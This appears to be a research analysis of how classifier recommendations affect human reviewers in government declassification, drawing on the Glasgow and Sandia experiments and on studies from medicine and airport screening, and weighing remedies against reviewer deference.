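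Whether a reviewer improves on the software seems to depend largely on which of them is better at the task. Nobody has published a fair comparison of the two for declassification, because the usual test treats the reviewers' own decisions as correct. Vaccaro and her co-authors found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence, so printing a score of 0.07 beside a cable may not help the reviewer judge it.

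Most of those experiments predate chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results support the second figure, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Still, people working with newer AI don't appear to outperform the better of the two alone.

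The averages don't show how often people catch a language model's mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and were about equally bad at spotting false statements and missing information. This shows weak checking but not necessarily deference, since physicians might overlook as much in a colleague's draft. They were also correcting a text, while a declassification reviewer judges someone else's text with a recommendation attached. But both tasks require people to notice something the AI failed to point out.

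Professional reviewers may do better than such results imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies but not in four others, all of which tested experts on tasks from their own work. When experts did show the bias on such tasks, the evidence was much weaker than in studies of online workers, who knew little about the task and had little reason to take care. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the question, but they are a good reason to give more weight to the experiments in which people at the University of Glasgow and Sandia National Laboratories reviewed documents than to results from tasks involving birds and hotel reviews.

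## Experiments with document reviewers

In the two experiments closest to declassification review, people judged government documents while software advised them. Researchers at the University of Glasgow tested newcomers to British sensitivity review. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, tested people who decide whether documents are classified. Together, the studies had at most 29 participants, so their details matter.

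### The Glasgow experiment

McDonald and colleagues recruited eight people who had a background in politics or international relations and knew the Freedom of Information Act, but weren't expert reviewers. Each had an hour of training and practised on eight documents. The study coordinator turned down another candidate who hadn't understood the task well enough. The eight then reviewed 60 real government documents and decided whether each contained sensitive personal information or information that could harm international relations.

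The documents came from a collection of 4,000 that 24 government reviewers had already judged. The researchers treated those judgements as correct, although only one reviewer had judged each document. They divided the 60 documents into three batches of 20, each with 5 sensitive documents and 15 harmless ones. One batch came with no predictions, and another came with predictions from a "medium" classifier, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.7, about as good as the research classifiers of the time. This classifier flagged three of the five sensitive documents and three of the 15 harmless ones. The predictions for the last batch always matched the reviewer's judgement.

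Both classifiers were simulated. For the medium one, the researchers took the experts' answers and added mistakes that a real classifier might make. Reviewers saw each prediction above the document before they started reading. They didn't know how accurate the predictions were, but their trainers had warned them to expect some errors. To agree that a document was sensitive, they were supposed to find and highlight the sensitive text.

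| | No predictions | Medium predictions | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents found | 33% | 58% | 85% |
| Harmless documents recognised | 68% | 80% | 77% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Words reviewed per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

Without predictions, the reviewers did no better than chance. They marked about a third of both the sensitive and the harmless documents as sensitive. But they agreed with each other roughly as often as expert reviewers do, so they weren't guessing at random. They seem to have shared an idea of what was sensitive that differed from the experts'.

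All eight reviewers did better with the medium predictions than with none. Six improved again with the perfect predictions, one scored the same and one did worse. McDonald and his co-authors attribute this second improvement mainly to reviewers recognising more harmless documents, but their table of individual scores shows that reviewers recognised slightly fewer harmless documents with the perfect predictions and many more sensitive ones.

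The second improvement may have been due to chance. In *How Sensitivity Classification Effectiveness Impacts Reviewers in Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019), McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis reported a significant difference between medium and perfect predictions (p = 0.040). In the 2020 paper, this difference was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between no predictions and medium ones remained significant.

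Reviewers worked much faster with medium predictions. A 500-word document would take them just under two minutes, compared with about three minutes and 20 seconds without predictions.

The design weakens all these comparisons because each kind of advice came with its own 20 documents, so nobody reviewed the same document with and without advice. The researchers varied the order of the batches, which helps control for practice and fatigue but not for differences between the documents. With only five sensitive documents in a batch, one or two unusually subtle ones could lower everyone's score. Part of the rise from 0.50 to 0.69 may therefore have come from easier documents.

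The documents without predictions were also shorter, averaging 427 words compared with 517 in the medium batch. Choosing an answer and typing a comment takes some time however short the document is, so reviewers would cover fewer words per minute in the batch with shorter documents. But even if every document had taken the same time, the difference in length would explain a speed difference of only 21%, and the observed difference was 72%.

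### Whether the reviewers copied the classifier

With the medium predictions, reviewers had almost the same balanced accuracy as the classifier, 0.69 compared with 0.70. They found 58% of the sensitive documents and the classifier found 60%, while both recognised 80% of the harmless ones. Reviewers who copied the predictions would have produced similar figures.

The individual scores show that at least seven of the eight reviewers rejected one or more of the classifier's predictions. A reviewer who copied every prediction would have found exactly three of the five sensitive documents and recognised 12 of the 15 harmless ones. Only one reviewer had those scores, and that reviewer could also have reached them by overruling the classifier an equal number of times in each direction.

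The batch with perfect predictions is easier to interpret, because every mistake a reviewer made there was also a rejection of correct advice. By our count from the individual scores, reviewers made 33 mistakes in 160 decisions, about one in five. None of the eight deferred to the perfect classifier throughout, and the reviewer who might have copied the medium classifier rejected four correct predictions in this batch. In 27 of the 33 cases, the reviewer erred towards secrecy by marking as sensitive a document the classifier had labelled harmless.

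Partial deference is much harder to rule out. If reviewers had copied the prediction for 60% of the documents and judged the rest at chance level, their balanced accuracy would have been 0.80 with perfect predictions, as observed, but only 0.62 with medium ones. The actual figure of 0.69 suggests that they used the medium predictions more skilfully, perhaps by following the ones that seemed right when they read the document. But the medium batch may also have been easier, or the difference may be due to chance, since there were only eight reviewers.

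Reviewers also agreed more with the perfect classifier than with the medium one (p = 0.038), although nobody had told them which was better. Had they copied every recommendation, they would have agreed equally with both. The simplest explanation is that they noticed some of the medium classifier's mistakes, though here too the documents differed.

The most direct evidence would be how often reviewers accepted a wrong prediction, but McDonald and his co-authors don't report this separately, and it can't be worked out from the published scores. The medium classifier misclassified two sensitive documents as harmless, so the eight reviewers had 16 chances in total to accept a prediction that would have led to a wrongful release. The scores are consistent with their having accepted anywhere from 0 to 14 of these predictions.

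A rough estimate requires one more assumption, that reviewers agreed with the medium classifier's correct flags as often as they agreed with the perfect classifier's, which was 85% of the time. They would then have found only about three of the 16 sensitive documents that the medium classifier missed, or 16%. That is about half the 33% that reviewers found without advice, and would suggest considerable automation bias.

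But similar reasoning about the harmless documents implies, strangely, that reviewers rejected about 90% of the medium classifier's false alarms, and so were right more often when the classifier was wrong than when it was right. This may have happened because they had to find sensitive text before agreeing with a flag, and these documents had none. It is at least as likely that the batches weren't similar enough for this kind of estimate. McDonald and his co-authors logged each decision, so a table of how reviewers responded to the wrong predictions could show which explanation is right.

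If reviewers did defer to the medium classifier, they had good reason to, because someone who scores 0.50 unaided does better by copying a classifier that scores 0.70. An expert who scored 0.85 alone would do worse by copying it. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether experts would follow a tool that is worse than they are, which is the more worrying case for a declassification office. McDonald and his co-authors suggest that governments could recruit less experienced reviewers, help them with predictions and keep the experts for riskier documents. Most reviewers would then have good reason to defer, and the quality of the review would depend heavily on the classifier.

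Reviewers worked faster when they agreed with a prediction than when they disagreed, by about 95 words a minute on average (p = 0.014). When they agreed with a prediction that a document was sensitive, they were 38% faster than when they reached the same decision without a prediction. When they rejected such a prediction, they were 16% slower than without one, though that difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers may have worked faster when they agreed because the prediction reassured them or because they stopped reading carefully, and the timings don't show which.

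Reviewers were slightly slower with perfect predictions than with medium ones, even though they had fewer errors to deal with. In his doctoral thesis, *A Framework for Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*, McDonald (2019) suggests that they were searching for mistakes the classifier hadn't made. This is plausible, but the difference wasn't significant, and he presents it as an idea for a further study.

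### Whether a higher confidence score makes people agree

The Glasgow screen also showed how confident the classifier supposedly was in each prediction, as a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.02 would have meant that the classifier had almost no confidence in its prediction, whatever that prediction was, whereas a State Department confidence score of 0.02 strongly favours release.

The researchers assigned these scores at random rather than calculating them from the documents. In each batch with predictions, seven documents had low confidence scores (below 0.35), six had medium scores and seven had high scores (above 0.7). The coordinator then checked that the scores seemed credible for the documents.

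Average agreement with the classifier rose with the displayed confidence. An overall test found a significant difference among the three confidence levels (p = 0.015), but no two levels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Levels compared | p-value after correction |
|---|---|
| Low and medium | 0.218 |
| Medium and high | 0.264 |
| Low and high | 0.095 |

These results are compatible, because the overall test gives some evidence that agreement varied with the displayed confidence, but the experiment was too small to show which levels differed. McDonald had earlier reported a significant rise in agreement from medium to high confidence (p = 0.031), using separate tests for each pair of levels. The 2020 paper, which used the stricter tests, concluded that reviewers did not agree significantly more as confidence increased. The displayed confidence had no significant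 effect on speed.

A real classifier tends to be more confident about easy documents, which reviewers also tend to judge correctly, so reviewers would agree more with its confident predictions even if they never saw the scores. Assigning the scores at random removes this link between confidence and difficulty, so a rise in agreement would have to come from displaying the scores. The inspection could have restored some of the link if the coordinator changed scores that looked out of place, for example by raising the confidence of an obviously correct prediction.

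If the effect is real, showing reviewers a score could make them defer more without making them more accurate, which is a reason to hide the score until they have decided.

### Sandia's derivative classifiers

A derivative classifier is trained to use an official classification guide to decide whether a document is classified. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Sandia researchers Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) ran two experiments on how software suggestions affect this work. The people they studied knew their subject well.

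In the first experiment, 14 people judged 24 excerpts about one weapon system, each roughly a paragraph long. Sixteen of the excerpts were classified. The screen showed a correct suggestion for half of the excerpts, a wrong one for a quarter and none for the rest. The researchers rotated the excerpts among these three conditions, so an excerpt with a correct suggestion for one person had a wrong suggestion or none for another. This avoids the main weakness of the Glasgow design.

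The suggestions imitated two kinds of tool. One was a machine-learning model that gave a score, listed the terms it had relied on and highlighted them in the text. The other was a rule-based model that matched the text to rules in the classification guide. It also showed the rules it had applied when it suggested that an excerpt was classified, but had no rules or highlighted terms to show when it suggested "unclassified".

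Correct suggestions made people better at telling classified excerpts from unclassified ones, and wrong suggestions made them worse. Both differences from unaided work were significant. The experiment therefore directly measures how wrong advice affects document reviewers' judgement, which the Glasgow paper does not do.

The most serious error for a classification office is missing a classified text. When the machine-learning model wrongly suggested "unclassified" and displayed its explanation, people detected 25% fewer classified excerpts than they did unaided. The researchers withheld the actual detection rates for security reasons, but if people had found 80 of 100 classified excerpts unaided, they would have found about 60 with this advice. When the rule-based model made the same mistake without an explanation, the researchers found no significant drop in detection.

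Stites and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to follow wrong advice when the model gave them more information. Earlier research on explanations makes this plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the tool. Every wrong "unclassified" suggestion with an explanation came from the machine-learning model, and every one without came from the rule-based model, so people may simply have found the machine-learning model more convincing. The paper also reports no significant difference in a direct comparison of the two kinds of wrong advice, which weakens the evidence that explanations made people more likely to follow it.

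The machine-learning model's explanations highlighted the same terms whether its suggestion was right or wrong. A person could therefore see terms that pointed to a secret next to a suggestion that there was none. People may have assumed that the model had already taken those terms into account and classed them as harmless.

The 25% figure is also imprecise. Each person probably saw only two classified excerpts with this kind of wrong advice, so there were about 28 judgements in total. The reported test statistic (t = 2.75) implies that the true drop could be anywhere from very roughly 5% to 45%.

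When the software wrongly called an unclassified excerpt classified, the main effect was delay. People who correctly rejected the suggestion took longer than people who had no advice, probably because they reread the text to make sure they hadn't missed anything. The Glasgow reviewers also seemed to slow down when they rejected a flag. An overcautious tool can therefore use up some of the staff time it was supposed to save.

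### Full documents and an interactive guide

Derivative classifiers don't normally judge single paragraphs, so the second experiment used whole documents of one to 113 pages. Seven people had access to an interactive classification guide beside the text. An existing rule-based model suggested classifications and marked the passages that had triggered each rule. People could jump from a rule to the relevant passage, or untick a rule and see how the suggested classification changed. They worked at their own pace and finished five to 14 documents each.

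An answer counted as correct only if the person chose both the right classification level and the right category. Correct suggestions doubled accuracy on classified documents, which implies that people working alone got no more than about half of them right. Correct suggestions also cut the time people took to reach an accurate decision by 42%.

Wrong suggestions had no clear effect on accuracy. It was 14% higher than without advice, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 85% lower to 113% higher. Each of the seven participants saw at most two wrong suggestions, so the result is based on no more than 14 decisions. Stites and colleagues think the interactive guide may have helped protect people from bad advice, but the results are also consistent with it having made them much less accurate. They didn't calculate significance tests for this experiment because it had so few participants.

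Participants also reported how confident they were in each decision. Those who accepted a wrong suggestion that a document was unclassified were more confident than those who correctly rejected one. If this holds more widely, a supervisor who rechecks only the decisions reviewers feel unsure about would see some of the correct rejections but miss the errors the software caused.

This finding also rests on very few decisions and could be explained in other ways. People have more reason to feel uncertain when they contradict a tool than when they agree with it, even if they are right. The people who accepted the suggestions may also have already been more confident, in which case the advice need not have raised anyone's confidence. Testing this would require asking the same people how sure they were before and after they saw the suggestion.

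### Later studies of reviewers

Nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment, although agencies that handle classified documents may have run unpublished tests. Recent research on similar documents has mostly addressed other questions. Larooij and Graus's summary of sensitivity-review research describes later systems that group related documents and choose which ones people should label first. These systems made reviewers more efficient, but that doesn't show whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes. *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities* (2025) used freedom-of-information requests to survey how public bodies use AI to redact documents, but it did not include an experiment on reviewers.

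Legal discovery, in which lawyers search a client's files for documents they must hand over, has a longer history of software-assisted review than declassification. But discovery reviewers usually read only the documents that the software marks as relevant. Searching for documents protected by lawyer-client privilege is closer to declassification, because the aim is to find what must not be released. In 2020 McDonald and colleagues found little research on classifying privileged documents. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) compares ways of reviewing documents for legal discovery, not how advice changes a reviewer's decision.

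*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models detect privacy leaks, comes somewhat closer. Reviewers judged documents on their own, then saw the verdicts and reasons of several models and could change their minds. The paper argues that the reviewers didn't defer, because in 802 of the 809 cases where their final judgements differed from the models', the person gave the failing verdict. This shows that the reviewers were stricter than the models, but they could still have dropped some of their original objections after seeing the models' reasons. Comparing each person's first and final judgements would be a better test of deference.

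*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on a related task, reviewing debt-collection cases in Los Angeles. A court can rule against a debtor who doesn't respond, but first someone must check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to check cases either alone or with a language model that recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on.

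Students with the model were right 5.3 percentage points more often and were 26% faster. They made fewer needless objections and appear to have missed fewer real defects. Going by the published rates, students working alone found about 67 of 89 defects, and those with the model found about 75. Part of the model's advantage may come from the rules of the experiment, because any requirement a student hadn't finished after ten minutes counted as satisfied, so slower students would have missed defects they never looked for.

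Worledge and colleagues found that students caught most of the model's mistakes. For each requirement, however, students with the model sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation in cases that students without it had judged correctly. Students with the model did slightly better than the model alone on nearly every requirement, which suggests that they were correcting it, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

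This result is more encouraging than Sandia's, and the difference may be in what people could check. A student who reads that the last payment was in December 2022 can open the page and look. The paper cites earlier studies in which a model's account of its reasoning made people rely too much on wrong advice, and others in which verifiable evidence reduced the problem. But a tool that recommends releasing a cable can't quote a passage that proves it harmless, because the claim is that nothing in the cable needs protection. To check that claim, a reviewer has to read the whole cable, whereas they can check a proposed exemption quickly by reading the passage that supports it.

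The study also shows how much experimental conditions can differ from those in a workplace. The students had a checklist of requirements and ten minutes for each case, while court staff average four minutes. In a sample of 92 real requests, the court had rejected none, although the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The students who worked alone were more willing to reject a case than the court had been. If declassification reviewers are similarly hurried, an experiment could overestimate how well they work without software and how often they overrule it.

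### How far the results carry over to declassification

The Glasgow task is closer to declassification than Sandia's. Its reviewers had to judge whether releasing information would harm a person or a relationship with another country, and they could not settle every case by following rules. Derivative classifiers decide whether information is secret under the current guide. A State Department reviewer also applies a guide, but has to decide whether a 25-year-old remark could still do serious harm, which may depend on what has happened since. A recommendation may have more influence when the answer is this uncertain.

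The Sandia participants, on the other hand, were much more like the people who do declassification work. They had training and a professional duty to protect secrets. They also missed more classified text after wrong advice, which is good evidence that expertise doesn't make a reviewer immune to it. The result doesn't show that declassification reviewers would be affected to the same degree.

The conditions in both laboratories could also have made people perform worse or better than they would in an office. The Sandia participants had never used the software before and knew that their answers would not lead to any release. They also judged documents in isolation, whereas in their normal work they could consult a colleague or return to a document later. With more practice, they might have learned when to distrust the tool. They might also have become complacent and trusted it too much, but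 a 30-minute session was too short for that to happen. The Glasgow coordinator sat in the room and checked periodically that participants were making credible judgements, which probably discouraged careless approval.

The biggest difference is how often the software was wrong.

| | Share of documents that were sensitive | Share of suggestions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, medium predictions | 25% | 25% |
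| Glasgow, perfect predictions | 25% | 0% |
| Sandia, excerpts | 67% | 33% |
| Sandia, full documents (as planned) | 75% | 25% |
| State's second sample of 1998 releases | About 0.5% | About 0.5% |

The figures in the last row come from the reviewers' own objections, so they would be too low if reviewers missed some exempt cables. Even so, wrong suggestions were far more common in the experiments, except in the Glasgow batch that had none, and were frequent enough for people to notice that the tool was unreliable. Stites and colleagues describe the errors in their second experiment as rare, but a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. None of these studies tested what happens when an excellent tool makes an occasional serious mistake, and other research suggests that people are worst at catching such errors.

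Still, we can use the Sandia result to see how much deference might change the earlier estimate of about 480 wrongful releases among State's unread 1998 cables. If seeing the software's recommendation had made State's reviewers miss a quarter of the exempt cables they would otherwise have caught, the estimate would rise to about 640. With the range of 5% to 45%, it would be about 500 to 870.

These figures may well be wrong for State, since they are based on an effect measured in 14 people who read paragraphs about a weapon system, and the drop appeared only when the software explained its advice. But they are large enough to justify testing State's own reviewers with and without the recommendation.

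## Ways to keep a reviewer's judgement independent

If a test showed that State's reviewers miss more exempt cables after seeing the software's recommendation, the simplest remedy would be to show it later or not at all. Researchers in medicine, airport security and other fields have tested this and several other remedies. Hardly any of these studies involved people who review government records, so the results can only suggest what might work in declassification.

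### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

In one design, the reviewer reads the cable and records a decision before the software shows its own. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice.

The order in which people see AI output and source material matters in other settings. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people an AI summary of Amazon reviews and some of the reviews. The summary had more influence on people who saw it first, while the reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. AI advice can also hide doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. This matters in declassification because a reviewer who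 no longer notices her own doubt won't ask a colleague about the cable.

In the best-known test of forcing, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after choosing an answer themselves, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. When the AI was wrong, 64% of the first group's answers followed it, compared with 48% under the three forcing designs, and the share of correct answers was 8% without forcing and 27% with it. People with no AI got 49% right on the same pictures, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

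The main objection to forcing is that it made no difference to accuracy across all the pictures, because people also followed less of the good advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which means they rejected 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Encouraging people like these to override more often would mostly create errors. The objection is weaker for proposed releases, where wrongly rejecting the AI's advice usually means a second look, while an informant's identity can't be made secret again once it is released.

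Recent results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people check AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. They conclude that asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But this prompt was significantly better only than one other prompt, and not significantly better than no prompt. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of judging the work correctly were less than half as high with this prompt as with no prompt.

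People can also drift towards the machine's answer after recording their own. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* wrote down their own estimates first, but their final estimates still gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own (0.44 and 0.55 in a regression). Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found instead that people paid little attention once the AI had agreed with them. Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw the AI's suggestion. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with the first choice of everyone who missed it.

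An agency could therefore treat the first decision as final, or let a second person settle any conflict with the software. The extra step takes little time, since Spillner's participants spent a median of about six seconds on their second decision. Reading takes longer, and a reviewer has to read a cable to form an independent view of it, so this design doesn't help with the four-fifths of cables that the State Department leaves unread.

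### Showing or hiding the confidence score

Showing reviewers the AI's confidence score could help them see where to be careful. In a breast-cancer study, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low AI confidence made people trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer over a diagnosis. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing confidence helped people follow correct suggestions and reject wrong ones.

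Other experiments found little benefit. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people and AI answered questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested showing people probabilities on two tasks, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles, people who saw a probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, more than any other group, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance. On logic problems from the American law-school admission test, people who saw probabilities got 47.0% right, and people who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5%.

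High AI certainty can also make people more confident in their own judgement. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their own confidence about a quarter of a point higher, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. The effect is small, but it would do harm in a check of proposed releases because every cable in that group has a score near 0, including the exempt ones that the software missed. Seeing 0.02 beside an informant's name would reassure a reviewer who needs to be warned.

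A supervisor can use the scores to choose which cables reviewers read, then hand over the cables without the scores. This answers the objection that hiding scores leaves reviewers without a guide to where to spend their time, and it adds almost nothing to the reviewing time.

### Explanations and highlighted passages

Explanations are supposed to let a reviewer check the software's reasons instead of taking its answer on trust. The evidence conflicts on whether they do this, sometimes within the same paper. Here is how often Cohen's participants corrected the AI's mistakes, with 20 people in each group.

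| What people saw | Errors corrected, visual puzzles | Errors corrected, logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and probabilities | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 16.2% | 47.5% |

On the logic problems, people with AI-written explanations got 72.5% of the answers right, more than the AI (60%) or any other group. They still missed more than half of the AI's errors. In a separate experiment on the visual puzzles, with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same (48.8%) but made people more confident.

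The conflict probably arises because some explanations were easier to check than others. A logic problem states every premise, so a reader can test an argument line by line. Checking an explanation of a visual pattern may be as hard as solving the puzzle. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people that fit this account, since explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone.

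By that standard, highlighting should help more with proposed exemptions than with proposed releases. Sandia's result with wrong "unclassified" advice is consistent with this.

Explanations also take time, whether or not people use them well. Spillner's participants spent 1.9 times as long on their second decision with highlighted data as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with text. A sensible compromise for declassification is to highlight passages that support an exemption and give no explanation for a release.

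### Making the reviewer mark the text

An agency can also ask reviewers to explain their decisions, as British sensitivity review does by having people mark the sensitive passages. Reviewers can't do this by clicking "agree", and they will find it harder to accept a wrong flag when there is no sensitive passage to mark.

No experiment has isolated the effect of this rule. The Glasgow study gives a rough indication of how much it might slow reviewers down. McDonald and colleagues found that people without predictions worked 40.5% more slowly on documents they judged sensitive than on those they judged harmless. Some of that gap may come from harder documents or more careful reading.

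The rule also makes withholding more work than releasing, because a reviewer has to mark text for an exemption but can release a cable with one click. This gives a tired reviewer a reason to release. For American records, that matches the legal presumption in favour of release, but it weakens a check meant to catch wrongful releases. An agency could balance the effort by asking the reviewer to mark the most sensitive passage in every cable and say briefly why it can or can't be released. For a report of a private conversation, the note might read "minister's view of tariffs, repeated in public the same year". Nobody appears to have tested this, but *Engaging with AI* found that people made better use of an AI's advice when it asked them questions.

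### A second reader

Two people who read the same record separately are unlikely to miss all the same things. The best figures come from medical researchers, who screen thousands of article summaries for the few that belong in a review. In a randomised trial described in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, a single screener missed 13% of the relevant studies on average and a pair missed 3%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, a pair would have missed slightly less than 2%, so some studies were hard for everyone.

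A second reader also protects an agency when the first reader is very poor. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* reports that single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0% to 58%.

A second screener adds a lot of time, since using one instead of two cuts it by about 60%. *Paper 2*, a guide to rapid reviews, recommends a faster version for medical researchers, in which a second person checks only the articles that the first rejected. The equivalent in declassification would be to recheck only the cables that the first reader would release, but those make up about 98% of the total, so this would save very little time. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* found that one screener was enough (98% to 100% of relevant studies kept) when an article failed for several reasons or on objective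 grounds. Similarly, an agency might save more time by giving a single reader the cables that only repeat published announcements.

How the two readers work together seems to matter a great deal. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which searching pictures in pairs did not improve people's detection of rare targets. What happens after a disagreement matters too. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* reports that in English breast screening, first readers wanted to recall 9.57% of women at their first screening and second readers 8.86%, but only 7.52% were recalled after arbitration. That spares many healthy women a worrying appointment. In declassification, an arbitrator who similarly tended to decide against the reader raising a concern would overrule some correct objections along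 with the mistaken ones.

Reviewers' judgement stays more independent when the software is a third reader than when it is one of the two. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists checked a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, so they weren't deferring to the machine more than to people, but final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a design in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI can only add cases to the meeting where they settle doubtful ones. A declassification office could copy this by letting the software send a cable to a senior reviewer but never cancel a person's objection.

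### Test records and feedback

Airport screeners, like reviewers of low-scoring cables, almost never see what they are looking for, because real bombs are so rare in luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how airports project pictures of weapons onto scans of real luggage, so that screeners see threats more often and find out at once whether they caught them. The airport can also measure each screener's performance, and those who fall below a monthly standard must retrain, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

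A declassification office could mix old cables that experts agree are exempt into a reviewer's queue. If she caught 40 out of 50, her catch rate for such cables would probably be between 67% and 89%. Reading the 50 would take two and a half hours at three minutes each. The test cables would have to resemble the ones the software misses, or a good score would be weak evidence that she would catch those. Staff would also need a reliable way to remove the test cables before release, because the agency would itself cause a wrongful release if it left one in.

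Feedback is harder to get right. In experiments described earlier, telling people after every answer whether they were right made them more reluctant to report rare targets. Yet *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that researchers had tried for missed rare targets, and the only one that worked used feedback. That remedy gave people short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, then returned them to ordinary trials without feedback. People found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

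These results are compatible if feedback teaches people how often to expect a target. Feedback on ordinary cables mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A weekly session on 30 old cables, half of them exempt, would teach reviewers to expect exempt material more often, and would take about an hour and a half. Experts who read the cables without seeing the software's scores should provide the feedback, because a reviewer who is corrected whenever she disagrees with the software will learn to agree with it.

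### Limits on daily volume

Tired or hurried reviewers have more reason to lean on a recommendation. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. But no published experiment seems to have tested a daily limit on document review. Slowing people down may not be enough, since forcing slower responses was one of the remedies that failed to improve detection of rare targets. Spillner's participants were right 75.1% of the time when they made their final choice in under two seconds and 66.8% when they took over 20 seconds, presumably because hard cases take longer.

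A daily limit also has an unusual drawback under American rules, because cables that nobody reads are declassified anyway. Six reviewers who each read at most 100 cables a day would get through up to 132,000 in a year of 220 working days. That would have covered the whole 1998 collection, but it is only a fifth of the 650,000 cables that State expected to review each year by 2030. The limit would make each reading more careful but leave far more cables unread.

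### What programmes use

The State Department's published accounts describe giving feedback on past errors by reinforcing guidance, and checking samples of decisions. These checks may not have been blind. British sensitivity review requires people to mark the text.

The accounts of State's programme don't mention locked first decisions, independent double review, test records or daily limits, though the department may use some of them. The evidence for double review and test records comes from medicine and airport security, and the evidence for locked first decisions comes from laboratory and online experiments. Researchers have tested showing scores and explanations to document reviewers, but only in small experiments in Glasgow and at Sandia.

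### One batch of 1,000 records

To compare the measures, take an invented batch of 1,000 records, of which 20 are exempt. The software flags 100 records, including 16 exempt ones, and clears 900, including the four it misses. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- Reading a record takes three minutes, with or without advice. People read the 100 flagged records in every arrangement and exempt the right 16.
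- A reader who sees no advice catches 80% of the missed records. Seeing wrong advice to release them cuts this by a quarter, to 60%, as in the experiment by Stites and colleagues.
- Recording a decision first wins back half of that loss, as in the meal experiment, so the reader catches 70%. The second decision takes another 13 seconds, the average for Spillner's participants.
- Two readers who see no advice catch 94% between them, if their mistakes overlap to the same degree as those of the literature screeners. One objection is enough to hold a record, and settling disagreements takes no time.
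- A targeted search picks 200 cleared records that scored close to the threshold or report confidential conversations. It includes three of the four misses.

| Arrangement | Misses caught, on average | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged records only | 0 | 5 |
| Flagged, plus a random 2% of the rest | 0.06 | 6 |
| Flagged, plus the targeted 200 without advice | 2.4 | 15 |
| All records, advice shown | 2.4 | 50 |
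| All records, advice shown, plus 50 test records | 2.4 to 3.2 | 53 |
| All records, own decision first | 2.8 | 54 |
| All records, advice hidden | 3.2 | 50 |
| All records, two readers, advice hidden | 3.8 | 100 |

There is no good figure for how much test records would help, so the range for them runs from no benefit to fully restoring the unaided catch rate.

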